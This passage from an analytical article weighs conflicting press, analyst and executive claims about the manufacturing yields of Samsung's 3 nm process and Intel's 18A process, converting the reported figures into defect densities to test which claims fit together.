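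Hwang's article has a mixed record on details that outsiders could check later. It correctly reported that the first chips had gone to a Chinese company. It also repeated a claim that Samsung was making 3 nm chips for Nvidia, Qualcomm and Google, among others. Eighteen months later, *Samsung claims its 3nm chips have stable performance and yield* (Shaik, 2024) reported that neither Nvidia nor Qualcomm had signed up for the second version of the process.

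News outlets inflated the 60–70% figure from spring 2023 as they repeated it. SamMobile (2023) wrote that it would be impressive "if" yields had reached that range during the development phase. Sohail's headline gave only the upper end, "up to 70 percent", and TechSpot's *Samsung's 3nm GAA node has yield rates of around 70 percent* presented that as the typical value. Theıphrase "development phase" is also odd, because Samsung had put the process into production ten months earlier. The figure may have described test chips, or the second version of the process, which was still in development.

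Park's estimate of 60% in July is better than most because he signed it and explained how yields could have improved. He wrote that Samsung had run more test wafers because factories were underused during a slump in the chip industry. Kim's article doesn't say which version of the process Park meant. Shilov (2023), in *Samsung Shipping First GAAFET Silicon; 3nm and 4nm Yields Are Improving*, assigned the figure to the first version and warned that outsiders couldn't verify it. Shaik (2023), in *Samsung's 3nm chip manufacturing yield may have surpassed TSMC's 3nm yield*, used it to suggest that Samsung had overtaken TSMC. But the only Samsung 3 nm product anyone had identified was a cryptocurrency-mining chip, while TSMC's first 3 nm customer was Apple.

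In October, Chosun reported a 3 nm yield of 50% for both companies. That month it also reported a yield of 70% for Samsung's 4 nm process. PhoneArena's *Samsung Foundry's 4nm yield doubles from 2022 to 70%* gives 70% for "4nm and 3nm GAA" together later in the article. Readers could therefore have concluded that Samsung's 3 nm yield was either 50% or 70%, depending on which summary of Chosun's reporting they read.

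### The claims of 2024 and 2025

From 2024, some reports gave separate yields for the two versions of the process. Writing for Notebookcheck, Ganti covered DealSite's reports in *Samsung Foundry 3 nm yields reportedly at "mid to high 50% range"* (2024) and *Samsung Foundry's second-get 3 nm node supposedly afflicted by low yields* (2024), and Sisa Journal's in *Samsung Foundry's second-gen 3 nm node yields are reportedly stuck at 20%* (2024). TrendForce covered ZDNet Korea's reporting in *Samsung’s 3nm Yield Reportedly Below 20%, Struggling for Mass Production* (2024), The Korea Times's in *Samsung Must Boost AI Processor Yields; 3nm Yield Reportedly at 20%* (2024) and ChosunBiz's in *Samsung’s 3nm Yield Reportedly Stuck at 50%, Far Behind TSMC’s 90%* (2025). Gizmochina relayed a report from Naver, a portal that carries news from many Korean outlets.

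| Published | Outlet | Version | Reported yield | Source given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | DealSite | not stated | mid to high 50s | not stated |
| May 2024 | DealSite | second | about 20% | not stated |
| June 2024 | ZDNet Korea | Exynos 2500 (second) | just under 20%, up from single digits in Q1 | not stated |
| Sept 2024 | The Korea Times | not stated | about 20% in Q2, up from single digits in Q1 | local analysts |
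| Nov 2024 | Sisa Journal | both | first 60%, second 20% | not stated |
| Nov 2024 | report on Naver | both | first 50–60%, second 20%, target 70% for each | not stated |
| 13 May 2025 | Chosun | not stated | above 60% | industry sources |
| 29 May 2025 | ChosunBiz | not stated | 50%, against more than 90% for TSMC | not stated |

DealSite's two figures show how reports can mislead when they don't separate the versions. A reader who took both as "the 3 nm yield" would have thought it had fallen by more than half in two months. Ganti noticed that the March report hadn't specified a version, so the two figures most likely describe different ones.

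The reports of about 20% for the second version may not be independent. The Korea Times may have been repeating ZDNet Korea, since it gave the same history of single digits in the first quarter and about 20% in the second. Ganti warned that Sisa Journal's 20% could also be old. If it was current, Samsung had made no progress in half a year. According to TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Trials 2nd Gen 3nm Chips, Aims for 60%+ Yield* (2024), in January the company was aiming for more than 60% within six months. In June, ZDNet Korea reported that the goal was now 60% by October.

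The same newspaper group published the two May 2025 figures 16 days apart. In an article about Samsung's progress towards 2 nm, Chun and Kim wrote that 3 nm yields had "recently surpassed 60%". ChosunBiz gave 50% in an article about customers leaving. Each figure suited its article's argument. The two figures could describe different versions of the process or different dies, but neither article says so.

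The 60% figure is especially suspect. Kim described a yield above 60% as the sign of stable production, and The Korea Times called it the general threshold for mass production. It was also Samsung's reported goal. If a source said only that yields were good enough for production, the press could easily have reported that as 60%.

### What Samsung said, and what its managers heard

Samsung repeatedly described its 3 nm yields in public as "stable". Shilov quoted a July 2023 statement that it was mass-producing the first version "with stable yields", and thought this might be a reply to a report in late 2022 that they were unstable. *Samsung Begins to Produce Third 3nm Chip Amid Massive Losses* (Shilov, 2023) reports that later that month Samsung credited "the stabilization of the 3nm process" for smooth production of its third gate-all-around product. At Samsung's foundry forum in July 2024,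 executives said the second version had "stable performance and yield".

These statements don't contradict even the lowest reports, because a process that yields 20% every week is stable. The 2024 statement came about two weeks after ZDNet Korea reported a yield just under 20% for the Exynos 2500, a phone processor. But the second version's first product was the Exynos W1000, a watch chip. If the phone processor yielded 20% and the watch chip had a quarter of its area, the watch chip would have yielded 67% under the Poisson model, or 58% under the negative binomial model with α = 2. Executives thinking of the watch chip could have been satisfied with the process while the phone processor had serious yield problems.

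Doubts about Samsung's internal yield figures predate 3 nm production. In February 2022, SamMobile (2022) reported that Samsung was investigating whether current and former foundry executives had falsified reports on 5 nm and 4 nm yields, and what had happened to money meant for improving them. Wccftech's *Samsung Investigating Fraudulent 4nm Advanced Chip Technology Yields* described the same two nodes, while TechPowerUp's *Samsung Employees Being Investigated for "Fabricating" Yields* (2022) added 3 nm. Samsung said it carried out such reviews regularly but gave no details.

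SemiAnalysis' *Samsung Electronics Cultural Issues Are Causing Disasters In Samsung Foundry* relayed the more serious allegation that the foundry had lied about all three nodes to customers and to Samsung's chairman. It found the reports credible because so many Korean outlets had carried them, but that is a weak reason when outlets copy one another. None of these accounts includes a finding, so the allegation remains unproven. If it was true, even a leak from a manager who had seen the official yield could be wrong.

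Managers can also get a misleading figure without anyone lying. SemiAnalysis had heard that functional yields on the Exynos 2200, a 4 nm phone processor, were fine but parametric yields were "horrendous". Rumours put the yield as low as 20%, which SemiAnalysis thought was too low. Samsung then reportedly cut the graphics unit's planned speed from 1.69 GHz to 1.29 GHz, and another source put parametric yield at about 80% under the relaxed limits.

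### The mining chip

The first 3 nm product that outsiders identified was a cryptocurrency-mining machine, the Whatsminer M56S++ from the Chinese company MicroBT. TechInsights found the process in the machine's chips in July 2023, as Lin reported in *TechInsights*. TechInsights' *MicroBT Whatsminer M56S++ Transistor Characterization* says that each machine contains 320 of the chips and identifies the process as the first version. PanSemi, another designer of mining hardware, was also using it.

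The discovery hardly narrows the range of possible yields. If the die measured 25 mm², a wafer would hold about 2,700, and MicroBT could build 1,000 machines from about 200 wafers at a yield of 60%, or from about 600 at 20%. Either is a small order for a large factory. Eric Chen, an analyst at DIGITIMES Research, told Lin that Samsung's 3 nm capacity was still small. His colleague John Wang thought yields were still low and that Samsung was taking any customers it could get to help improve its yields.

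Mining chips are also unusually easy to make. Shilov describes them as small and full of regular structures, with little SRAM. According to Sohail, Chosun's sources considered the chips incomplete because they lacked the SRAM of a normal logic chip, and TechSpot's *Samsung and TSMC 3nm yields could be as low as 50 percent* repeated the objection. Miners may also accept chips with a few dead computing units among the many identical ones, which would raise the sellable yield.

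The mining chip's small size may explain why the November 2024 reports gave yields of 50–60% for the first version and 20% for the second. The first version's only customer was a maker of mining chips, according to Ganti's summary of Sisa Journal, while most reports on the second version concerned the Exynos 2500. If the 25 mm² mining chip yielded 60%, the defect density under the Poisson model was 2.0 per cm², and a 100 mm² phone processor on the same process would have yielded 13%. The negative binomial model with α = 2 gives 21%. The two versions could therefore have had about the same defect density, though Gizmochina and others took the figures to mean that the second version was much worse.

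### The Exynos 2500

Samsung's Galaxy S25 phones, launched in early 2025, provide the best test of the reports of 20% yields. Samsung had hoped to use the Exynos 2500 in them but bought Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Elite for the whole range. In November 2024 SamMobile wrote that low yields had probably forced the decision by leaving the foundry unable to make enough chips for a flagship series.

The Snapdragon's price makes this explanation more convincing. PhoneArena's *Samsung Foundry's pathetic 3nm yield could lead to a major processor shakeup* gave an expected price of $237.50 to $260. If a 3 nm wafer cost Samsung $20,000 and held 500 Exynos dies, each good die would cost $200 at a 20% yield and $67 at 60%, before packaging and testing. Using the Exynos would then have saved Samsung more than $150 a phone at 60% but little at 20%, and the lower yield would have required three times as many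 wafers.

Samsung could still have had another reason, since a chip that ran too hot or too slowly might have been unfit for a flagship phone at any functional yield. The decision is strong evidence that something was wrong with the Exynos 2500 in late 2024 and good evidence that the yield was well below 60%, but we can't tell from it whether the yield was 10%, 20% or 30%.

The Exynos 2500 reached customers a few months later. Samsung listed it as in mass production in June 2025, according to Wccftech's *Samsung Exynos 2500 goes official as first 3nm GAA chipset*, and launched it in the Galaxy Z Flip 7, a folding phone, in July. TechInsights' *Samsung Exynos 2500 (3nm) CMOS Process Analysis* (2025) found that the chip was made on the second version of Samsung's 3 nm process. This ruled out, at least for this model, a rumour in TrendForce's *Samsung May Outsource Exynos Production to TSMC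 Due to Low 3nm Yield* (2024) that TSMC might make Exynos chips instead. Chun and Kim had called the Exynos 2500 project a failure only weeks before Samsung announced the chip.

The launch suggests that yields had improved since 2024, but it doesn't show by how much. A folding phone sells far fewer units than the S series, so Samsung needed fewer good dies. TechInsights' *Samsung Foundry Challenges Limit Exynos 2500 to Flip 7* (2025) attributes the chip's narrow use to problems at the foundry. Samsung also had a financial reason to accept a mediocre yield. Its spending on phone processors had risen 37% to 4.79 trillion won in the first quarter of 2025. According to TrendForce, the newspaper JoongAng Ilbo saw the use of the Exynos more as a way to cut costs than as a sign of confidence in the process.

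Samsung may also have raised the yield by lowering the required clock speed so that more dies would pass, as it reportedly did with the Exynos 2200. TechInsights notes that the graphics unit runs at a slightly lower clock speed than its predecessor, though real-world performance is better. But designers often run a larger graphics unit more slowly to save power, so the lower speed is only weak evidence of this.

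### Why Qualcomm and Google chose TSMC

SamMobile reported that by February 2022, Qualcomm was already believed to have given all its 3 nm orders to TSMC. Samsung had not yet started 3 nm production, so its production yields can't have been the reason. Articles about Samsung's yields still often cite lost customers as proof, and Qualcomm is the usual example.

Qualcomm was reacting at least partly to Samsung's 5 nm and 4 nm processes. Reports in early 2022 put the yield of its 4 nm Snapdragon 8 Gen 1 at 35% at Samsung, compared with 70% for TSMC's 4 nm process. SemiAnalysis instead emphasised power use, reporting that Qualcomm had to run its Samsung-made processors at much higher power to reach their performance targets. PhoneArena and Sohail assumed that Qualcomm paid for defective dies, but SemiAnalysis had heard that Qualcomm and Nvidia paid Samsung only for good ones. If SemiAnalysis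 was right, poor yields mainly threatened Qualcomm's supply, and excess power use would have been the more immediate problem.

Qualcomm could have returned to Samsung once 3 nm production was under way, but an official familiar with Samsung's plans told Chosun in October 2023 that this would be difficult unless yields reached 70%. Qualcomm had the Snapdragon 8 Elite made only at TSMC. This could mean that Samsung's yields stayed below 70%, but Qualcomm may also have stopped trusting Samsung.

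Google's move has a similar timing problem. Samsung made Google's Tensor G4 phone processor at 4 nm, but TSMC made the Tensor G5, which went on sale in 2025. In May 2025, ChosunBiz linked the switch to Samsung's 50% yield. A complex chip usually goes on sale about two years after its designer chooses a process, so Google probably decided in 2023, when published yields for Samsung's 3 nm process ranged from 50% to 70%. Google may have had better information from Samsung, or it may have switched for other reasons.

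One such reason, according to Fan in *Samsung squeezed*, is that Google wanted to catch up with rival phones in performance and power efficiency. Google had also committed its Tensor chips to TSMC for three to five years, through at least the Pixel 14, according to the website 9to5Google. An agreement that long would cover later nodes too, so it reflects a judgement about the two companies more than about one year's yields. Fan quotes a Korean expert who made the same point about customers in general, saying that foundries depend on trust and that Samsung had lost it through its yield problems.

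Samsung could have kept some customers by charging less, but only if its yields were moderate. TechSpot put TSMC's 3 nm wafers at around $20,000 each in 2022. If TSMC's yield was 90%, Samsung would have had to charge $13,300 a wafer at a yield of 60%, $11,100 at 50% and $4,400 at 20% to match TSMC's cost per good die. A struggling foundry might offer a discount of a third to attract a large customer, but it would be unlikely to offer one of almost 80%.

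TSMC's shortage of 3 nm capacity should have pushed customers towards Samsung. TSMC more than tripled that capacity in 2024 and still couldn't meet demand, according to a TechNews report that TrendForce relayed. Customers kept queuing at TSMC while Samsung was looking for orders, which is better evidence of a real problem at Samsung than any single company's choice. Fan also relays Korean reports that several firms had left Samsung after failed test runs. Such failures would be even more direct evidence, but the reports named neither the firms nor what had failed.

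### Which claims fit together

The available evidence best fits low yields on the second version in 2024. Several reports agree, though some may have copied each other, and Samsung's choice of processor for the Galaxy S25 would be hard to explain if yields had reached 60%. This evidence does not support the exact figure of 20%.

A rise from 20% to ChosunBiz's 50% by May 2025 would also be plausible if both figures described the Exynos 2500. Under the Poisson model, the average number of fatal faults per die would have fallen by 57%, from 1.6 to 0.7. If the 20% figure dates from the second quarter of 2024, that drop would have taken about a year, which is slower than TSMC's progress on its 2 nm test chip, where the number fell by two-thirds in eleven months. If it dates from November 2024, the drop would have taken only six months. The slower timetable is easier to believe and supports Ganti's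 suspicion that the November figure was old. But ChosunBiz described its 50% as the result of three years of mass production, which suggests that it was for the first version of the process.

The first version's reported yields are harder to explain. If all the reports are right, its yield fell from 60–70% in spring 2023 to 50% that October, and was 50–60% in November 2024. Yields normally improve over 18 months of production. This process may have stalled because it had few customers, and Gizmochina suggested that Samsung was moving engineers to 2 nm. But the 2023 figures are at least as likely to have been too high or to have described a smaller chip. Nobody can tell which explanation is right, because no outlet specified the die or the test.

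ChosunBiz's comparison with TSMC can't be tested either. For dies of equal size, yields of 50% and 90% would mean that Samsung had 6.6 times TSMC's defect density under the Poisson model. If the 50% came from a 25 mm² mining chip and the 90% from a 100 mm² phone processor, the ratio would be 26. TSMC's yield was also disputed. In January 2023 Taiwanese media put its 3 nm yield as high as 85%, while Korean industry sources told Hwang it was 50% at most. Brett Simpson's estimate later that year was 55%, much closer to the Korean figure. By 2025 even Korean outlets reported a TSMC yield above 90%, and the company's full order book makes it easy to believe that it has a large lead over Samsung, whatever the exact ratio.

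## Who was right about the yields of Intel's 18A process?

Between September 2024 and November 2026, people inside and outside Intel gave figures for 18A that imply anything from 5% to almost 90% good dies. The process improved during that time, but that can't explain the whole spread, because some claims about the same month conflict.

18A combines gate-all-around transistors with power wires that run underneath the transistors instead of above them. The most detailed claims concern the compute die, which holds the processor cores, of Panther Lake, the first big 18A product. TechSpot put the die's area at about 114 mm² before the launch, and a contributor to a SemiWiki thread used the same number in 2026, but neither cites a measurement. A 10% error in the area would change the defect densities below by about 10%, which is far smaller than the differences between the claims.

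### 2024: a defect density and a rumour

On 4 September 2024, Ben Sell, a vice president at Intel, wrote in *Continued Momentum for Intel 18A* (Sell, 2024) that the process's defect density was below 0.40. He used the figure to explain why Intel was moving engineers off 20A, the process due just before 18A. He didn't give a unit or say which chip or test the figure came from, and the press took it to be per square centimetre. On that reading, the Poisson formula gives a yield of at least 63% for the Panther Lake die. TechSpot used several formulas and got yields from 50% to 68%. Tom's Hardware's comparison with TSMC put Intel slightly behind but not in trouble. TSMC's 7 nm and 5 nm processes had reached about 0.33 three quarters before mass production, which was about the stage 18A was then at.

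The same day, Reuters reported that Broadcom had received prototype 18A wafers in August and decided that the process wasn't ready for mass production. Reuters gave no yield. SiliconANGLE, relaying the story in *New Intel chip production process reportedly underperformed in Broadcom test* (2024), pointed out that the problem could be the yield or the chips' performance. Intel replied that 18A was "healthy and yielding well", while Broadcom said it hadn't finished its evaluation. Neither reply contradicts the report, since Intel didn't plan volume production until 2025.

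Broadcom's wafers were also a poor guide to the finished process, because they relied on an early design kit. According to Sell, version 1.0 of the kit came out only in July, too late for wafers delivered in August. heise online's *Intel's ex-chief Gelsinger comments on controversy over 18A yield* reports that the analyst Patrick Moorhead made a similar objection and that Pat Gelsinger agreed with him.

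The 10% rumour began that December, as Gelsinger left Intel. It first appeared, as far as is known, in a New York Times article of 2 December, which a reader quoted beneath the note by Irrational Analysis. An unnamed person told the newspaper that 30% of TSMC's 2 nm chips were free of flaws, compared with less than 10% of Intel's 18A chips. The Korean newspaper Chosun then printed the 10% figure in an article about Gelsinger's departure. HotHardware's *Intel Downplays Reports Of 18A Chip Yield Woes Following Broadcom Chip Test* noted that Chosun gave no source, and TrendForce's *Intel Struggles Persist as 18A Process Rumored to Report Low 10% Yield* (2024) presented the figure alongside Reuters' account of the Broadcom tests. Many readers therefore took it for Broadcom's result, but Irrational Analysis thought it described Panther Lake.

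Whether a yield below 10% contradicts Intel's figure of "below 0.40" defects per cm² depends on the size of the die. On the Panther Lake die, such a yield means more than 2.0 defects per cm², five times Intel's limit. On an 800 mm² AI processor of the kind Broadcom designs, it means more than 0.29, which is compatible with Intel's figure.

The same person's figure for TSMC gives a partial check on the large-die reading. If TSMC's 30% also came from an 800 mm² die, its defect density was 0.15, which would be remarkably good so long before production. If the density was instead about 0.33, as on TSMC's earlier nodes, the die measured roughly 365 mm² and Intel's density was above 0.63. For any die area, the Poisson formula gives Intel at least 1.9 times as many fatal flaws as TSMC, a wider gap than Sell's number implies. These comparisons assume that the source compared dies of equal size and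 counted flaws the same way for both companies.

Gelsinger's well-known post about percentages and die sizes did not deny the rumour. Wccftech dates it to 7 December and shows that he was replying to another analyst, Dan Nystedt, whose remark was about TSMC, according to HotHardware. In a separate reply to Moorhead, who had dismissed the Broadcom story as fake news, Gelsinger praised the 18A team. He gave no yield figure in either post.

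### 2025: 55% or 10%?

In July 2025 KeyBanc told clients that 18A yields had reached 55%, up from 50% a quarter earlier, and forecast 70% by the end of the year. Wccftech's *Intel Reportedly Making Progress With 18A Yields* quotes the note, which also put TSMC's 2 nm process at 65% and Samsung's at about 40%. KeyBanc attributed the Intel figure to "constructive feedback" and did not say which die or test it was based on.

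Weeks later Reuters published a far lower figure, in an article that CTech republished in full as *Intel's 'Hail Mary' manufacturing push meets harsh reality*. Two people briefed on Intel's test data said that about 5% of Panther Lake dies had met Intel's specifications in late 2024. One of them put the share at around 10% by the summer and warned that Intel could quote a higher number by counting chips that missed some performance targets.

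Zinsner, Intel's finance chief, disputed the figures. "Yields are better than that," he told Reuters, but he gave no number for either date and Intel declined to provide one. He also conceded that even the yields he expected by year-end would not help Intel's profit margin.

The 10% figure is consistent with the sources' other remarks. They said that Panther Lake had about three times too many defects for Intel to start high-volume production, and three people said that Intel had in the past wanted a yield above 50% before increasing output. Under the Poisson formula, tripling the defect density cubes the yield, so if the acceptable density gives a 50% yield, three times that density gives 12.5%, whatever the die size.

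Another reading fits just as well, in which the industry standard the sources had in mind was 0.2 defects per cm². Panther Lake would then have had 0.6 defects per cm², and half its dies would have worked. The yield would have been 10% if only one in five of those working dies met every performance target. KeyBanc's 50% to 55% and Reuters' 10% could therefore describe the same wafers.

Intel next said, at its Tech Tour event, that defect density on 18A was at an all-time low, according to Zuhair in *Intel’s ‘Highly-Anticipated’ 18A Node Achieves Record-Low Defect Density*. A process whose defects are falling keeps setting new lows, so the statement adds little without a number.

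The 7% figure comes from a remark in November 2025 by John Pitzer, Intel's head of investor relations. OC3D's *Intel confirms steady 18A yield improvements and 14A progress* reports him saying that the industry's average yield improvement on a new process was about 7% a month and that Panther Lake was "now on that curve". He added that when Tan took over in March, he found yields unsatisfactory and progress erratic. TrendForce's *Intel’s Two-Front Push* (2025) shortened the 7% remark in its headline to 18A yields rising 7% monthly, which presented an industry average as a measured rate for Intel.

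### 2026: from uneven wafers to 70%

KeyBanc raised its estimate to "over 60%" in January 2026, in a note that Chen (2026) posted on SemiWiki under the title *KeyBanc's TSMC/Intel/Samsung yield benchmark (1/13/2026)*. That was well short of the 70% it had forecast for the previous quarter. Nine days later, Tan told investors that yields were improving by 7% to 8% a month, but that Intel still had to reduce variation and defect density and had not quite reached the industry's leading standard.

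That variation included the differences between wafers that Zinsner described to an investor conference in March. Tom's Hardware thought he more likely meant parametric yield than functional yield. Zinsner said Intel was making good progress in reducing these differences, and he expected yields to run slightly ahead of schedule for the year. He also said Intel had let production slow a little to get yields onto a steady path.

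The next outside figure, reported in about June, was 50%, lower than KeyBanc's estimate of about 65% for that quarter. It appeared in Chen's *Morgan Stanley reports Intel 18A yield at 50%*, which relayed a social-media post about a research note by the bank Morgan Stanley.

In July two reports described a much improved process. The research firm BlueFin reported that Intel had fixed the differences in yield between wafers (Shilov, 2026, *Intel 18A wafer-to-wafer yield issues fixed, report claims*). TechSpot added that BlueFin's report suggested a defect density near the lower end of 0.1 to 0.2, which would give a yield of up to 89% on the Panther Lake die. KeyBanc's figure of 85% followed less than two weeks later. TechNews traced that figure through Wccftech to a research note supplied by two social-media users. HotHardware's *Intel May Ditch TSMC For Its Own Foundry* shows that KeyBanc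 used the improvement to support the claim that Intel itself would make 80% to 90% of the dies for its next PC processor.

Tan told a conference in Austin on 18 November that yields were "now at 70%", with no measure stated, according to *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process* (Rojas, 2026). 凤凰网 reported him as saying that yields had been quite poor when he became chief executive.

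Tan also announced the first outside customer. *Intel signs its first outside 18A customer* (Stan, 2026) reported that the customer will use 18A-P, a later version of the process. EconoTimes' *Intel Shares Rise 5.38% After 18A-P Customer, Microsoft EMIB Plans* (2026) then mistakenly gave Tan's 70% figure for 18A as the yield of 18A-P. 18A-P had entered trial production only in June, and nobody has published a yield for it.

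### The claims as defect densities

The table converts each claim with the Poisson formula, as if every percentage were a functional yield on a 114 mm² die.

| Date of the yield | Who claimed it | Claim | What it counts | Implied D0 per cm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2024 | Intel | D0 below 0.40 | not stated | below 0.40 (yield above 63%) |
| Late 2024 | New York Times' source | under 10% | chips without flaws, die not stated | above 2.0 |
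| Late 2024 | Reuters' sources | about 5% | Panther Lake dies that meet specifications | 2.6 |
| Spring 2025 | KeyBanc | 50% | not stated | 0.61 |
| July 2025 | KeyBanc | 55% | not stated | 0.52 |
| Summer 2025 | Reuters' source | about 10% | Panther Lake dies that meet specifications | 2.0 |
| Jan 2026 | KeyBanc | over 60% | not stated | below 0.45 |
| Spring 2026 | KeyBanc | about 65% | not stated | 0.38 |
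| About June 2026 | Morgan Stanley, second-hand | 50% | not stated | 0.61 |
| July 2026 | BlueFin | D0 near 0.1 | not stated | 0.1 (yield 89%) |
| July 2026 | KeyBanc | 85% | not stated | 0.14 |
| Nov 2026 | Tan | 70% | not stated | 0.31 |

If defects cluster with α = 2, Tan's 70% yield gives a defect density of 0.34 instead of 0.31, and KeyBanc's 85% gives 0.15 instead of 0.14. The formula matters much more at very low yields, where Reuters' 5% gives 6.1 instead of 2.6. The densities calculated from Reuters' figures are not true defect densities, because those figures also count dies that worked but missed a performance target as failures.

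Intel's 2024 figure looks odd beside Tan's. If both describe the same kind of loss on the same die, defect density fell by only about a fifth in 26 months, from 0.40 to 0.31. The defect density of TSMC's 5 nm process fell from roughly 1 to 0.1 in eight months. Such a slow decline is also incompatible with Intel's statements about steady monthly gains. Either Sell's number must have left out most of the causes of failure in Panther Lake dies, or Tan's 70% includes losses that a defect density omits.

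### Testing "7% a month"

KeyBanc and Reuters disagreed most in July 2025, 16 months before Tan's 70% figure. Over those 16 months, a relative gain of 7% a month would multiply the yield by 2.95, and a gain of 7 percentage points a month would add 112 points. If the share of bad dies shrank by 7% a month instead, it would end at 31% of its starting value.

| Yield in July 2025 | Nov 2026, if each month is 1.07 times the last | Nov 2026, if the gain is 7 points a month | Nov 2026, if bad dies shrink 7% a month |
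|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (Reuters) | 30% | 122% | 72% |
| 23.7% | 70% | 136% | 76% |
| 55% (KeyBanc) | 162% | 167% | 86% |

The percentage-point reading is impossible whatever the starting yield. Even if the count starts in November 2025, when Pitzer spoke, gaining 7 points a month for 12 months would mean that yields started at minus 14%. Yields may have risen by 7 points in some months, but not in every month until November 2026.

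A SemiWiki contributor who claims to know Intel's data supports the relative reading. In the thread Chen started, this person wrote that Intel got 1.07^12, or 2.25, times as many good Panther Lake dies per wafer in May 2026 as a year earlier. The contributor said Intel counts good dies when it tests the wafer, before packaging losses and sorting by speed. When asked whether the yield had therefore reached 70% to 80%, the contributor said no. Nobody can check this anonymous claim, but it specifies the die, the test and the period, which hardly any other claim about 18A does.

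If the yield in May 2026 was below 70%, then the yield in May 2025 was below 31%. KeyBanc's 50% figure for spring 2025 can't be the same measure, because a 2.25-fold increase from 50% would put the yield above 100%.

If the share of bad dies shrinks by 7% a month, Reuters' 10% yield rises almost exactly to Tan's 70%. KeyBanc's 55% rises to 81% by July 2026, close to the 85% that KeyBanc then published. Because the formula fits both conflicting histories, it can't show which one happened.

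Working backwards from Tan's 70% is more informative. On the relative reading, the yield was 24% in July 2025, 36% in January 2026 and 47% in May 2026. If the improvement is instead read as a reduction in bad dies, the yields for those months were 4%, 38% and 54%. Both May figures are fairly close to Morgan Stanley's 50%, and both January figures are far below KeyBanc's "over 60%". The 10% that Zinsner disputed falls between the two July figures.

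This calculation assumes that the rate held throughout, but Intel never said so. Pitzer said only that Panther Lake was on the curve by November 2025. If yields rose at that rate from then until May 2026, reached 70% and stopped rising, the yield in November 2025 would have been 47% under the relative reading or 54% under the other reading. Those figures would make KeyBanc's estimate much more plausible. But Tan and Zinsner (2026), in *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments*, reported in July that 18A yields were still ahead of expectations, and the anonymous contributor denied that they had reached 70% by May. The higher figures for late 2025 do fit Intel's old rule of waiting for 50% before raising output, if Intel followed the rule for Panther Lake.

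The rate can't continue for long in any case. From 70%, a relative gain of 7% a month would take the yield past 100% in the sixth month.

### Could different tests explain the gaps?

Speed and power limits are the best explanation for the gap between KeyBanc's 55% and Reuters' 10%. Reuters' source said the count excluded dies that missed a performance target. TrendForce's *Intel Says 18A May Reach Strong Margins by 2027* (2026) reports a later account from Zinsner that fits this explanation. He said that in early 2025 Intel was struggling to improve performance and yield together, and then concentrated on performance before turning to yield. A process with unsettled performance would have produced many dies that worked but missed the specification. Zinsner's denial could also be literally true, since Intel could choose a looser count.

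The 15-point gap between KeyBanc's 85% in July and Tan's 70% in November is harder to explain, because yields should have risen in between. KeyBanc might have counted a smaller die. At the defect density that gives 70% on a 114 mm² die, a 52 mm² die would yield 85%. Intel was also making Wildcat Lake laptop chips and Clearwater Forest server chips on 18A by then, and the reports of KeyBanc's note don't specify which die the 85% refers to.

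Alternatively, KeyBanc may have meant sellable yield. If 70% of dies are perfect, the Poisson formula gives another 25% with exactly one fault. Intel could sell 85% of its dies if about 60% of those single faults fell in a core or memory block that it could switch off. But the yield was probably lower in July than in November. If it was 53%, as the relative reading implies, Intel would have had to sell nearly every die with a single fault, which is unlikely because so much of the chip's circuitry has to work.

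Tan's figure could also be the stricter one. If 85% of dies passed the wafer test and 82% of those survived packaging and the final speed test, 70% would reach customers. Samsung's process reportedly lost an even larger share of dies at those stages. But Tan had little reason to choose the least flattering measure for an audience that included potential customers, and the industry usually reads such a figure as functional yield. Alternatively, 85% may have been the yield of only the best wafers, with a much lower average, but BlueFin had just reported that the large differences between wafers were gone.

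### Intel's case and its critics' case

Intel's output supports its account. Tan and Zinsner reported that 18A output in the second quarter of 2026 was about 25% above target, and that PC makers had more than 400 designs using the new laptop chips. The cost of the main Panther Lake model had also fallen by half since January. If yields had stayed at 10%, making that many chips would have been ruinously expensive. For a year, executives said broadly the same thing, that yields were poor in early 2025, steadier by autumn and ahead of plan by the following spring. They also reported bad news, such as the uneven wafers and thin margins, which makes their account more believable than the bare assurance in September 2024 that 18A was "yielding well".

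The critics' best evidence comes from Intel's own executives. Pitzer described erratic progress, Tan described what he inherited, and Zinsner admitted that Intel "tried to do too much at once", a remark reported by The Register and copied to SemiWiki. In all three accounts, the process was in worse shape than Sell's post suggested. Tan has a motive to make the starting point look bad, since that makes his own record look better. But Zinsner was finance chief throughout, so he had no such motive to criticise the earlier period.

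Critics also object to how Intel has disclosed its yields. Irrational Analysis observed that Intel released its defect density on the day the Broadcom story appeared, and suggested that the company was relying on investors not to know about parametric yield. Sell's stated reason for the release, the end of 20A, was also real news, so the timing proves little. The stronger objection is that in more than two years Intel has never given a yield together with the die and the test it applies to. "Ahead of targets" is no substitute, because Intel sets the targets and doesn't publish them.

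A signed customer is modest support for Intel's account, since the customer presumably saw confidential yield data before committing. But Rojas reported that Intel has disclosed neither the customer's name nor the size of the order, and 18A-P offers better performance than the version Tan's 70% figure applies to. A small first order would also be a cheap way for a chip designer to test whether Intel can deliver.

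### Which claims survive

Reuters' report on Broadcom was right that 18A was not ready for mass production in August 2024. The first outside customer signed more than two years later. The report included no yield figure, so it is not evidence for the 10% yield that other outlets attributed to it.

Reuters' figures of 5% and then 10% are the most credible percentages for the period before Panther Lake's launch, if they count only dies that met every specification. They score about 5 out of 8 on the scale used for Samsung's leaks, because the sources had been briefed on test data and specified the die, the test and the dates. The rate and end point that Intel later gave are compatible with them. The figures are probably too low to be functional yields, although the anonymous contributor's account implies that even the yield at wafer test was below about a third in spring 2025.

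Sell's figure of "below 0.40" may have been an accurate count of random defects on some chip, but it was a misleading guide to Panther Lake. It implies a 63% yield for that product, which is barely compatible with yields that were still poor six months later. People who used the figure in December 2024 to call the rumour of a 10% yield impossible were wrong, and so were those who treated the rumour as a defect density.

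KeyBanc was right that yields were rising, but its estimates were probably too high at almost every date. Its forecast of 70% for late 2025 came true about a year late, if Tan meant the same measure. Its 85% estimate scores 1 out of 8, with the one point given for being an original estimate, and it can be right only if it described another die or a looser test. BlueFin's report that wafers had become more consistent is plausible, given Intel's output that summer. The defect density near 0.1 is implausible unless it omits most of the losses included in Tan's figure.

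Tan's 70% is the best single estimate of 18A's yield in late 2026. Inventing it would have been legally dangerous, and it fits the slower improvement Intel had described better than the leap in KeyBanc's figures. If 70% is the functional yield of the Panther Lake compute die, defect density was 0.31 per cm². If it also counts dies that missed their speed or power limits as failures, and 90% of working dies met those limits, functional yield was 78% and defect density was 0.22 per cm².

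## How can conflicting evidence be turned into a range?

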